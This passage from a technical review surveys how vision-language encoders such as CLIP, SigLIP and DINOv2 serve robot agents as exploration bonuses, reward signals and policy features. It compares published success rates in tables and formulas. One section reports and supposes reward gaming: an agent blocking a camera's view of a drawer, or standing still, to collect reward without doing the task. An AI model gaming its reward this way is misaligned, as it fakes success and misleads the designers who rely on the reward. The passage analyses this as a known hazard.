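| Twelve large rooms | Did not learn | 4.06 |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 2.07 | 5.13 |
| The same, larger | 7.92 | 8.15 |
| Maze with blocked doors | 29.02 | 16.53 |

CLIP still did best on four of six tasks. But RIDE, which had failed completely on the smaller key task in the 2022 study, now learned that task more than twice as fast as CLIP. Andres and Del Ser suspect that the frozen encoder adapts poorly to rooms with many kinds of objects.

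They also removed the visit count. The CLIP agent then needed 14.92 million steps instead of 0.58 million on the seven small rooms, which made it slower than RIDE, at 3.19 million. So a large share of its speed came from counting visits, which does not depend on CLIP and is easy only where a program can recognise a state exactly. On the larger room mazes, however, the CLIP agent still learned without the count and RIDE did not.

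Neither of these CLIP studies included a self-supervised encoder, so the question Tam and colleagues left open remains open. More recent exploration methods have tended to drop embedding distance. In *SENSEI* (2025), a vision-language model picks the more interesting of two images, and a smaller network learns a reward from many such choices. The agent goes to interesting states and explores from there. It collected more task reward than Plan2Explore, a leading method without such guidance, although the rewards became less reliable when objects hid one another. In *CDE* (2025), a network learns to reconstruct the outline of the object the task is about, and its error serves as the exploration bonus. The agent is therefore rewarded for unfamiliar views of that object and much less for changes elsewhere. Both methods explicitly define what counts as new, whereas Tam and colleagues relied on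 the choices caption writers had already made.

### Similarity to a sentence as the task reward

Embeddings can also replace the task reward itself. A designer writes one sentence that describes success, and the agent's reward is the cosine similarity between that sentence and the current camera image:

$$R(s) = \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{s}$$

where **g** is the embedding of the sentence and **s** that of the image, both of length one. This saves the designer from writing a formula for something like "sitting in the lotus position", which is hard to express in joint angles.

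Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, first tested CLIP as a source of reward on two classic tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. In the standard pole task, the episode ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward would teach the agent to balance. They removed that rule to make sure the agent was learning from CLIP's reward, and the agent succeeded. The car agent failed with the standard line drawing of a hill but succeeded when the researchers drew a realistic mountain and car. They conjecture that plain graphics are too unlike the photographs CLIP was trained on.

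They could also sharpen the reward with a second sentence that describes the ordinary state, such as "a humanoid robot". Let **b** be the embedding of this baseline sentence, also of length one. The reward becomes

$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\right\rVert^2$$

where proj_L projects the image embedding onto the line through **b** and **g**. With α = 0, the formula reduces to the plain similarity **s** · **g**. Larger values of α discard more of what the image contains besides the difference between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling". This is close in spirit to the correction that Jeon and colleagues applied to text queries. It helped the realistic car and the smaller CLIP models, but didn't rescue any of the humanoid tasks that failed without it.

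The main experiment trained a simulated humanoid robot to hold eight poses, each described by the first sentence the researchers thought of. One of the researchers judged 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. Kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits all reached 100%. Hands on hips reached 64%, while crossed arms and standing on one leg were both at 0%. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. Realistic rendering again mattered a great deal. On the kneeling task, success was 36% with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic ones, and 100% with a better camera angle as well.

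Model size mattered even more. The robot never learned to kneel with any of three smaller CLIP models, but always did with the largest public one.

A gentler measure shows less of a cliff. Rocamonde and colleagues computed a distance between the CLIP reward and human yes-or-no labels,

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two. A perfect reward has D = 0, and an unrelated one about 0.71. The distance fell smoothly as models grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their size. So each larger model separated kneeling from other poses a little better, and at some point the difference became clear enough for an agent to learn from. The result rests on one pose and two training runs per model, and nobody could have predicted from the smooth curve where the jump would come.

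Like any raw CLIP similarity, this reward also means little without other captions to compare it with. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes a reward closer to the way CLIP was trained. It applies a softmax to the similarities between the image and a fixed list of goals, and gives a reward of 1 if the probability of the right goal exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the image has similarity 0.27 with "lift the plate" and 0.24 and 0.22 with two other goals, then at a temperature of 0.01 the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), about 0.95. But similarities of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10 give the same probability, even though the image may match none of the goals, because the softmax only compares the goals on the list with each other.

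Another approach rewards changes in the scene. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one version of the reward is the dot product of two differences. The first is the embedding of the current image minus that of the episode's first image, so anything that stays the same in the scene cancels out. The second is the embedding of "open the microwave" minus that of "close the microwave". The paper used such rewards only to pretrain an agent, which then learned a cup-lifting task by fine-tuning. CLIP worked reasonably well for pretraining, and R3M, an alternative encoder, did so more consistently.

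### Rewards that an agent can exploit

Reinforcement learning favors whatever behavior raises the reward, so a rare error in the reward can matter more than its average accuracy. For example, a reward might rate 99% of frames correctly but give the maximum score when the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of a closed drawer. If blocking the view is easier than opening the drawer, an agent will probably learn to block the view. Tests on ordinary images would be unlikely to reveal this problem because such images seldom include that pose.

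The humanoid study shows a mild mismatch between CLIP reward and success. For each pose, Rocamonde and colleagues evaluated the version of the agent that had earned the most CLIP reward across four training runs. For crossed arms, that version never succeeded. They conjecture that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, so an agent could earn nearly the full reward by standing still. This is plausible because image-text encoders score poorly on tests of small differences between images.

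They left open how reliable such rewards remain when an agent optimises against them for longer, and advised anyone using them to monitor the trained agent independently. They warned that the risk grows with the complexity of the task, since one sentence may not contain everything the designer wants. For example, "The plate is in the sink" doesn't specify that the plate should be in one piece.

### Steering a robot by similarity

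It is possible to skip the learning and let similarity move the robot directly. Shibata, Deguchi and Taguchi (2024), in *CLIP Feature-Based Randomized Control Using Images and Text*, gave a robot two sentences, the instruction and its opposite, such as "place a green chair under the table" and "place a green chair away from the table". The robot alternates between two kinds of step. First it moves a little in a random direction and compares the images from before and after. If h is the image embedding at each moment and g₁ and g₂ are the embeddings of the two sentences, the score of the move is

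$$\cos(h_t - h_{t-1},\, g_1) - \cos(h_t - h_{t-1},\, g_2)$$

If a step to the right gives a positive score, the robot moves further right, and if the score is negative, it moves left. The method requires no policy training, so it transfers between robots.

The table gives the percentage of successful attempts with two CLIP models as released and with the smaller one after fine-tuning.

| Task | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32, fine-tuned |
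|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: open a drawer | 22 | 49 | 94 |
| Simulated: close a drawer | 59 | 66 | 93 |
| Simulated: open a door | 17 | 21 | 82 |
| Simulated: close a door | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Simulated: open a window | 87 | 89 | 90 |
| Simulated: close a window | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Real: chair under a table | 43 | 23 | 83 |
| Real: red box beside a yellow box | 27 | 50 | 80 |

Some of the high scores had little to do with CLIP. ViT-B/32 chose the correct one of the two sentences for only 55% of the images of the closing door, where chance is 50%, yet the robot closed the door in 96% of attempts. The controller had access to the handle's position and an extra term that pulled the arm towards it, which presumably pushed the door shut. Moving towards the handle isn't enough to open a drawer or a door, because the arm must also pull, and the released models did badly on these tasks.

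On the real robots, a two-wheeled vehicle and a small arm, the released models succeeded in 23 to 50% of 30 attempts. The larger model did better with the box and worse with the chair, so the humanoid study's finding about model size does not fully hold here. The set-up also made the task easier, because the object was already fixed to the robot, a motion-capture system reported its position, and the camera didn't move.

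Fine-tuning raised success to 80% or more, but the training labels came from measured distances between each object and its target. The tuned model had therefore learned what progress looks like from the simulator or the motion-capture system, so its success is weak evidence of what it had learned from captions. Shibata and colleagues describe the original CLIP as good at naming objects but unsuited to recognising motions such as opening and closing.

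### Judges that watch the whole attempt

Much work from 2025 and 2026 replaces the similarity score with a vision-language model that judges images or video of an attempt. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) surveys the field, which now includes models that check a robot's actions while it works as well as models that train it. Not all of these systems depend on language. Of those cited in *RoboValue* (2026), TimeRewarder learns from the distance in time between frames of ordinary video, and Robometer learns from comparisons between whole attempts.

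A judge of this kind can use the order of events, which a single image embedding can't, and it can take a longer description of the task, but its accuracy is still limited. *RoboReward* (2026) introduces an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to score robot attempts. On the accompanying benchmark, the model's scores were off by 0.665 on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.811 for GPT-5, two general-purpose models from OpenAI.

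The same paper shows three robot attempts that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robot reasoning, scored incorrectly. In the first, the robot collapsed beside the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave it 5 out of 5 for pulling the drawer out. In the second, the robot did open the drawer and got 2 out of 5. In the third, a toy monkey hung above a towel, and the model gave full marks for placing it on the towel. An agent trained on the first score would have no incentive to open the drawer.

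These are errors about state and position, which image-text encoders also handle badly, although we can't tell from the scores alone whether the judge's image encoder or its language model is at fault. Researchers have started to measure such errors systematically. *FailBench* (2026) tests how reliably vision-language models judge whether a robot has succeeded, and *RoboValue* compares reward models on simulated and real robots.

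## Encoder comparisons: navigation and manipulation policies with different visual features

In most of the reinforcement learning experiments, the embeddings only supplied a reward, and the policy had its own image network. To test whether the features help an agent choose actions, researchers give them to the policy as input. They train several copies of the same policy on the same data in the same way, changing only the visual encoder. Any difference in success should then come from the features.

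The encoders differ in size, input resolution, and whether they work best with patch features or a single vector, as well as in how they were trained. When an image encoder has no matching text encoder, researchers usually use CLIP's to process the instruction. Success rates are also noisy, because a real robot may attempt each task only a dozen times.

### Finding objects with CLIP features

*Simple but Effective* (Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues, 2021) is an early comparison of visual encoders in agents that move through simulated homes. Its agent, EmbCLIP, passes each camera image through CLIP's frozen ResNet-50 encoder and keeps a 7-by-7 grid of features instead of the pooled embedding. A small network combines the grid with a code for the goal, a recurrent network adds memory of earlier frames, and a final layer chooses an action, such as moving ahead or turning right. An otherwise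 identical agent used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels.

In RoboTHOR object search, the agent starts at a random spot and looks for one of twelve kinds of object, such as an apple. It succeeds if it stops within a metre of the object with the object in view. EmbCLIP succeeded in 47% of episodes, compared with 28% for the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard. The same agent with an ImageNet-trained encoder succeeded in 34%. Changing the encoder therefore accounts for 13 points of the 19-point lead, and other differences between the agents account for the rest.

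| Task | CLIP features | ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object (RoboTHOR) | 47% | 34% |
| Find an object (Habitat) | 18% | 13% |
| Go to given coordinates (Habitat) | 97% | 94% |
| Put a room back in order (iTHOR) | 17% | 7% |

For the last task, the agent receives one image of the room as it is and one of the room as it should be, and is scored on a strict measure of how many objects it put right. EmbCLIP roughly doubled the score of the best earlier entry, which is 8% in the paper's summary and 9% in its results table. The gain from the encoder alone was slightly larger, since the same agent with an ImageNet encoder did worse than that entry.

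Khandelwal and colleagues also say that EmbCLIP beat the winners of Habitat's 2021 object search challenge. It scored higher on a measure that rewards short paths (0.08 against 0.07 and 0.06), but it found the object less often, in 18% of episodes against the winners' 21% and 24%.

Linear probes on the two encoders suggest why CLIP helped. Probes on CLIP's features were better at predicting which of 52 kinds of object were in view (an F1 score of 0.530 against 0.502), which part of the image they were in (0.452 against 0.387), whether an object was close enough to pick up (67.7% against 63.8%), and how many steps the agent could take before hitting something (31.5% against 28.7%).

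Those probes used an average of the feature grid. When Khandelwal and colleagues used CLIP's pooled embedding instead, accuracy on free space fell to 25.7%, below the ImageNet network's. This fits the theory, since CLIP is trained to match only the pooled embedding to the caption, and hardly any caption depends on how many steps of clear floor lie ahead. The grid evidently kept some of that information.

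Khandelwal and colleagues compared CLIP only with an ImageNet classifier, so their results can't separate the effect of captions from the effect of CLIP's larger and more varied set of training images. They raise this question but leave it open. Tam and colleagues' exploration experiments used the same kind of comparison and have the same limitation.

Testing a self-supervised encoder would help to fill this gap. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) extended a study of nine encoders, including CLIP and two DINO models, to navigation in simulated kitchens. A simple test of the features predicted how well the encoders would navigate, with a correlation of 0.73, but the paper does not report each encoder's success rate. It is therefore still unclear whether DINO features would have worked as well as CLIP's in EmbCLIP.

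### A real robot with nine encoders

Grasping and pouring need more precise features than walking to an apple. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared nine frozen encoders, eight existing ones and their own, CAIP, on a robot with two arms and two five-fingered hands. They trained a new policy for each combination of task and encoder, using 200 demonstrations per task (150 for pouring), and tested each policy in 12 trials.

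CAIP uses SigLIP's loss but replaces the caption with a record of hand motion. Sharma and colleagues estimated the position of every finger joint in about 32,000 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands. Training then matched each image, combined with the instruction text, to about the next two seconds of movement. By the reasoning that applies to captions, this loss rewards an encoder for the details that change what the hands do next, such as where a handle is. The table gives scores in per cent for CAIP and three of the existing encoders.

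| Task | DINOv2 | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 | CAIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold shorts | 22.9 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 68.8 |
| Pour almonds into a cup | 81.3 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 83.3 |
| Put fruit in a basket | 52.1 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 56.3 |
| Pump soap into a bowl | 50.0 | 83.3 | 93.8 | 100.0 |
| Pull a lamp chain | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Pull out a tissue | 20.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 72.9 |
| Average | 42.0 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 76.0 |

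Sharma and colleagues call these figures success rates, but every task except the lamp gives partial credit. For example, a robot that picks up the tissue box without pulling out a tissue earns a quarter of a point. A score of 25% on that task could mean the robot picked up the box in all 12 trials but never pulled out a tissue, or that it finished the task three times and scored zero in the other nine trials.

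Over all 72 trials, DINOv2 earned 30.25 points, SigLIP 30.5 and SigLIP 2 31.25. The highest and lowest scores differ by one successful trial. If each trial independently had a 42% chance of success, an average over 72 trials would typically miss the true rate by about 6 percentage points. The three averages differ by at most 1.4 percentage points, so the results can't rank these encoders. CAIP earned 54.75 points, far outside that margin.

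Despite the near-tie, the encoders differed widely on some tasks. DINOv2 was 46 points ahead of SigLIP 2 at pouring and 44 points behind at pumping soap. With 12 trials per task, these gaps are uncertain, but they are probably too large to be due to chance alone. An encoder's average therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

CAIP started from SigLIP 2's weights, so it had learned from captions before it learned from hand motion. Its lead therefore doesn't show that captions are useless for robots. The comparison with SigLIP 2 shows that the additional training helped a great deal on this robot, even though the SigLIP 2 baseline was a larger network and processed higher-resolution images.

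Encoder size also matters. On three of the tasks, the smallest version of CAIP averaged 47.9%, the middle version (the one in the table) 81.3% and the largest 87.5%. The 33-point gap between the smallest and middle versions is as large as CAIP's lead over the existing encoders. DINOv2 tied with the two SigLIP models in this comparison despite being a smaller network and working at a lower resolution, which is somewhat to its credit.

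In a simulator with a single arm and an ordinary gripper, the gaps between encoders were much smaller. CAIP succeeded in 28 of 36 trials, SigLIP 2 in 26 and DINOv2 in 25. Training on hand motion may help robots with human-like hands more than robots with grippers, a bias that Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

### Decoding the physical state from the features

Dong and colleagues wanted a quick way to predict which encoder will suit a robot. A simulator provides the exact state of its world, so they tested how much of that state a linear layer can recover from frozen features. For each object, they averaged the features inside its bounding box and used the result to predict the object's position, orientation, size and material. They predicted the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the position of its gripper from the average over the whole image.

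Each encoder m then gets a score that combines its results r on all these properties:

$$S_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{r_{m,a} - \min_{m'} r_{m',a}}{\max_{m'} r_{m',a} - \min_{m'} r_{m',a}}$$

where A is the set of properties. The best encoder on a property gets 1 for it and the worst gets 0. If three encoders classify materials with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy, they get 1, 0.5 and 0 for material, and the final score is the average over all properties.

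Dong and colleagues compared this score with the success of policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task in four simulated settings. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across the settings and averaged 0.75. The best earlier measure, which involves training the policy on five demonstrations per task, had an average correlation of 0.35. ImageNet classification accuracy had an average correlation of −0.02. In a setting that simulates Google's robot, encoders with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to produce less successful policies (a correlation of −0.66).

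Khandelwal and colleagues had already found, with four encoders, that ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted success at object search. Both results count against the idea that an encoder helps an agent mainly by recognising categories. A robot that recognises a carrot, for example, still has to determine its orientation.

The best single predictor varied by setting. It was how well the features encoded object size in MetaWorld and RoboCasa, gripper position in the Google setting, and object orientation with a small arm called WidowX. Captions rarely mention any of these properties. CLIP and SigLIP also scored badly on orientation in the tests of fine distinctions, and the repairs didn't help with it.

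No encoder did best everywhere. The table averages the success rates that Dong and colleagues list for each task.

| Simulated setting | CLIP | DINOv2 | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 kitchen tasks | 26.5% | 30.8% | 32.0% (first DINO) |
| Google robot, 6 tasks | 21.7% | 28.2% | 36.3% (R3M) |
| WidowX arm, 4 tasks | 12.0% | 8.5% | 22.8% (R3M) |

R3M learned from first-person videos of people, partly by matching them with descriptions of the action. In RoboCasa, CLIP ranked last of the nine encoders, but all nine scored within 6 points of each other, and none exceeded 8% on any of the eight pick-and-place tasks. In MetaWorld, which has cartoonish graphics, CLIP scored 56.2% and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 65.0%. Dong and colleagues attribute CLIP's lower score to the difference between such graphics and web photographs. Rocamonde and colleagues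 gave the same explanation for their results with a line-drawn car.

Each correlation is based on only nine encoders, and the score has been misleading at least once. On the WidowX arm, MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, scored high because it predicted some properties that matter little there, but it succeeded in only 3.5% of attempts. However, the simulated scores also predicted the ranking of five encoders on a real arm.

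An experiment by Dong and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the physical state matters. They fine-tuned five encoders together with the policy in MetaWorld, with and without an extra loss for predicting the state. The extra loss raised success by 2.8 points for DINOv2, 3.6 for CLIP and 5.7 to 7.2 for the other three. Encoders apparently don't learn all the useful information about the state from demonstrations alone.

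### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Most of these comparisons freeze the encoder, which can handicap the policy severely.

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests CoRP, a policy with 49 million parameters and no vision-language model. It uses a small DINOv2 encoder for the camera images and a tiny text encoder for the instruction. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks, CoRP succeeded 97.0% of the time, about as often as policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

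When Chen and colleagues froze DINOv2 and trained everything else, success fell to 77.2%. The same architecture, trained from random weights along with the policy, reached 78.1%. On these tasks, DINOv2's pretraining on images therefore raised success by almost 19 points when the encoder was fine-tuned, but didn't help when it was frozen. A small probe that predicted the robot's next actions from the visual features explained 81% of the variation with the fine-tuned encoder and 24% with the frozen one.

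The remaining comparisons in that study involve a ResNet-34, which did worse starting from ImageNet weights (74.5%) than from random ones (82.1%). Chen and colleagues tested no encoder trained on captions, so their results can't show whether CLIP or SigLIP would have lost as much from freezing or gained as much from fine-tuning. They also used a single random seed for training.

*JEPA Dots* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between frozen and trained encoders on the same 40 tasks. Two sizes of frozen V-JEPA 2.1, a self-supervised video encoder, scored 68.8% and 69.9%, while a small ResNet-18 trained together with the policy scored 84.9%. Freezing may not explain the whole gap, because the systems also differ in their training objectives and in how they process the images. But tripling the size of the frozen system added only about one point.

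Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, both frozen and fine-tuned, in *DynaFLIP*. They trained the same policy with each encoder on five suites of LIBERO tasks. They fine-tuned the encoders with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. The table shows mean success rates.

| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 22.7% | 76.1% |
| SigLIP | 30.5% | 79.1% |
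| DINOv2 | 37.2% | 78.3% |

With frozen encoders, DINOv2 was 14.5 points ahead of CLIP. After fine-tuning, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP were within 3 points of each other, with SigLIP slightly ahead. In MetaWorld, fine-tuning raised CLIP from 56.2% to 76.5%, level with DINOv2 (76.7%) and well above the ImageNet transformer (68.3%) that had beaten it when both were frozen.

Comparing frozen encoders mostly measures how easily a policy can use their features unchanged. By that measure, DINOv2 looks better suited to LIBERO than the encoders trained on captions. When policy training can also change the features, having a large and varied set of training images seems to matter more than whether the images came with text.

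The policy built around an encoder can affect success rates more than the choice of encoder. On the four LIBERO suites that both studies used, frozen DINOv2 averaged 77.2% success in Chen and colleagues' policy and 42.9% in Lee and colleagues'. This 34.3-point difference is more than twice the gap between DINOv2 and CLIP. A ranking of encoders therefore applies only to the policy used to produce it, and success rates from different papers are weak evidence of which encoder is better.

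### DINOv2 combined with CLIP or SigLIP

Lee and colleagues paired both CLIP and DINOv2 image features with instructions encoded by CLIP's text encoder. If having the image and the instruction in one embedding space helped a policy, CLIP image features should have had the advantage. With all the encoders frozen, they did worse than DINOv2 features, scoring 1.5% against 33.5% on the suite of tasks with different objects. A policy trained on demonstrations evidently learns its own links between words and image features, at least for the instructions in its training data.

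Researchers also combine two image encoders, hoping to get object categories from one and precise geometry from the other. OpenVLA, a policy built on a vision-language model, combines SigLIP and DINOv2 this way. Lee and colleagues tried a similar combination on a real robot arm. They added a second, frozen encoder to π0.5, a large robot policy whose own image encoder comes from the SigLIP family, and fed the new encoder's features into the part of the policy that generates actions.

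When they then moved objects to new positions and added clutter, the versions with CLIP or SigLIP as the second encoder often failed to grasp precisely. When they used new objects and new instructions, the version with DINOv2 often handled objects unrelated to the instruction.

We would expect this pattern if captions teach categories and training on images alone teaches geometry. It is also the best sign in these studies that captions help an agent act on the right thing. However, Lee and colleagues describe the failures without counting them by type, and they designed the experiment to show the strengths of their own encoder. The result also suggests that adding a second encoder doesn't give a policy the strengths of both. π0.5 already had an encoder trained on captions, yet with DINOv2 added, the robot reached for the wrong things.

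Lee and colleagues added language to DINOv2 by training it further on 260,000 clips of robots and people. The loss for the resulting encoder, DynaFLIP, aligns three embeddings of each clip: the change between two frames, a sentence describing the action, and the 3D motion of points in the scene. With the encoder frozen, the success rate on four LIBERO suites fell from 44.0% to 35.4% when the sentences were left out of training, and to 37.1% when the 3D motion was left out.

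Language helped within this method, but on those suites the full DynaFLIP scored only about one point above plain DINOv2, which scored 42.9%. DINOv2 also scored well above the versions of DynaFLIP with a part missing. Nearly all of DynaFLIP's lead comes from LIBERO-90, a larger suite of 90 tasks, where it scored 31.7% and DINOv2 scored 14.4%.

### Instructions on closed task sets

Most of these benchmarks are closed task sets, in which the policy trains on every task it will be tested on and only details such as object positions change. Chen and colleagues showed how little an instruction may matter under these conditions by training the same policy without its text encoder.

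Removing the instruction lowered success on LIBERO-Goal from 95.8% to 9.2%. On the other three LIBERO suites, success fell by at most 11.2 points, and on the Object suite it didn't fall. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, removing the instruction raised success slightly, from 75.8% to 78.5%.

A short formula explains the difference. Let o be the camera images, s the state of the robot, a the action and κ the goal. Without an instruction, the policy can only learn the average behaviour over all goals that fit the scene:

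$$p(a \mid o, s) = \sum_{\kappa} p(a \mid o, s, \kappa)\, p(\kappa \mid o, s)$$

If only one goal fits the scene, its probability is 1 and the instruction adds no information. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so each goal has a probability of about one tenth. The policy in effect picks a goal at random and succeeds about a tenth of the time.

The instruction also has to affect what the policy takes from the image. CoRP compresses the 256 patch features from each camera into 48 vectors, and the instruction influences which details they keep. When Chen and colleagues passed on all the patch features instead, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 95.8% to 55.8%, even though this discarded no information. Changing the instruction altered the compressed features by 49.7% but the full set by only 5.4%.

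In Sharma and colleagues' robot experiments, each policy learned only one task, so its instruction never changed and gave it no information. The experiments therefore could not test whether an encoder linked words to objects.

The main practical benefit of word-like categories should be that an agent can deal with something it has never practised on. If the demonstrations include cups and plates, and someone then asks for a ladle, features that already group ladles together and connect them with the word could help the robot find one. Closed task sets don't test this benefit, which matters for the argument from captions. They test whether a policy can learn to handle a fixed list of objects, and any features that distinguish those objects are enough for that.

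In a small test, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a search agent on 8 of the 12 kinds of object in RoboTHOR, giving it each goal as an embedding from CLIP's text encoder. They then tested it on the other four kinds, which it had never been asked to look for. The agent found trained objects in 17.0% of episodes and new ones in 8.1%, compared with 2% for an agent that moved at random.

| New object | CLIP agent | Random agent |
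|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14.7% | 1.3% |
| Basketball | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Television | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| House plant | 5.3% | 4.7% |

Some of what the agent learned carried over to new words, but more than half of the gain came from apples, and the agent did hardly better than chance on house plants. It trained for only 60 million steps, compared with 200 million for the main agent, and its success rates are so low that a better-trained agent might show a different pattern. No version used another image encoder, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from CLIP's image features.

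A manipulation experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would leave some objects out of the demonstrations, place them among familiar ones in the test, and ask for them by name. They would run the same policy with SigLIP and with DINOv3, using the same text encoder for both, and record separately whether the robot reached for the right object and whether it grasped it. If captions help as predicted, the SigLIP policy should reach for the right object more often, even if it grasps less reliably. Lee and colleagues' test with new objects and instructions comes closest to this, but they scored only whether the whole task succeeded.

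## Robot policies built on vision-language models

The policies compared so far mostly received their features from one or two image encoders. Researchers build many recent robot policies by taking a complete vision-language model (VLM), which can already answer questions about pictures, and training it further to control a robot. The resulting policy is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). Many VLMs process images with SigLIP, a contrastively trained encoder, so VLAs have become the main way that robots use contrastively trained features.

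### How a VLA produces movements

In a vision-language model, the visual encoder computes features for patches of the image, and a small layer converts each one into a vector of the size the language model uses for a word. The language model then processes these vectors and the words of the instruction as one sequence. Google's PaliGemma works this way with a SigLIP encoder, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence built its policies π0 and π0.5 on PaliGemma. OpenVLA passes its combined SigLIP and DINOv2 features to the language model Llama 2.

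A VLM produces words, so designers have to add a way to produce movements. OpenVLA divides the range of each number in a movement command into 256 bins, and the language model predicts a bin as if it were the next word. π0 adds a second network, the action expert, which reads the language model's internal vectors. It starts from random numbers A and adjusts them in small steps until they form an action chunk, a short series of movements:

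$$A \leftarrow A + \delta\, v$$

Here δ is the step size, and v is the network's prediction, given the images and the instruction, of how the numbers should change.

Some policies use the same encoders without the large language model. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to join frozen DINOv2 and SigLIP features and compresses them into 64 vectors for the action generator.

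The success of a vision-language-action model (VLA) is even weaker evidence about what its image encoder learned from captions than the success of other fine-tuned policies, because a VLA's SigLIP encoder has usually been trained on the vision-language model's own tasks as well as on robot demonstrations.

### Nine vision-language models in the same policy

If VLAs' skill comes from what VLMs know, better VLMs should make better robot policies. *VLM4VLA* (ICLR 2026) tested this on nine open VLMs. The researchers added one learned vector, the action query, to the end of each model's input, and a small network converted the language model's output for that vector into an action chunk. These additions increased the parameter count by less than 1% (for example, 6.6 million parameters added to Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 3.8 billion). The researchers trained all the parameters on robot demonstrations, with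 one camera image as input and no measurements of the arm's position. They avoided π0's step-by-step generation because the success rate of a single π0 policy, restarted from identical conditions, could vary by up to 20 points either way.

They used three simulated benchmarks. In Calvin, the policy trains in three versions of a tabletop scene and is tested in a fourth, where its score is how many of five tasks it completes in a row. In SimplerEnv, it trains on recordings of a real robot and attempts four tasks in simulation. Libero-10 has ten long tasks. The table shows six of the nine models.

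| VLM | Parameters | Calvin (tasks out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 billion | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 billion | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

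The policies' ranking on SimplerEnv is almost the reverse of their ranking on Calvin. Scores on general question-answering tests had a correlation of 0.84 with success on Calvin, but −0.36 with success on SimplerEnv and −0.19 with success on Libero-10.

These correlations are rough. The nine models had not all taken the same question-answering tests, so the researchers scored PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 on the few tests they had and lowered their scores. SimplerEnv allows only 96 attempts per policy, which leaves an uncertainty of about 5 points, and the paper reports each policy's best checkpoint. The ranking also depends heavily on the cube-stacking task, which Kosmos-2 completed in 7 of 24 attempts and no Qwen model ever completed. Without that task, Qwen3-VL-8B would lead Kosmos-2 by 78% to 71%. The evidence against a general link is therefore weaker than the negative correlations suggest,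 but two of the three benchmarks also show no sign that a better VLM makes a better policy.

The same study shows how much each policy depends on its pretrained weights.

| | PaliGemma 1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvin, everything fine-tuned | 3.51 | 3.86 | 4.06 |
| Calvin, visual encoder frozen | 0.50 | 2.86 | 2.82 |
| Calvin, random starting weights | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.77 |
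| SimplerEnv, everything fine-tuned | 55.3% | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| SimplerEnv, visual encoder frozen | 13.3% | 24.0% | 25.5% |
| SimplerEnv, random starting weights | 14.5% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The PaliGemma policy with a frozen SigLIP encoder did worse on both benchmarks than the same network trained from random weights, even though its language model was pretrained and trainable. Freezing the word embeddings lowered the Calvin score by at most 0.18 tasks. Larger images didn't help the policies with frozen encoders, and the Qwen2.5-VL-3B one fell slightly, from 2.86 tasks at 224 pixels to 2.72 at 768.

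*VLM4VLA* also tests whether the frozen features perform poorly because they suit simulated images badly. Before building a policy on Qwen3-VL-4B, the researchers trained the model to predict a real robot's movements from real camera images. With the visual encoder frozen throughout, the policy scored 28.0% on SimplerEnv, compared with 27.6% without the extra training. When the encoder could learn during the extra training and was frozen afterwards, the policy scored 45.7%. Since these images were real, *VLM4VLA* concludes that control needs visual details that ordinary VLM training does not teach. Scores were higher still when the encoder could also learn during policy training, at 56.3% without the extra training and 59.4% with it.

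### Keeping or changing the pretrained weights

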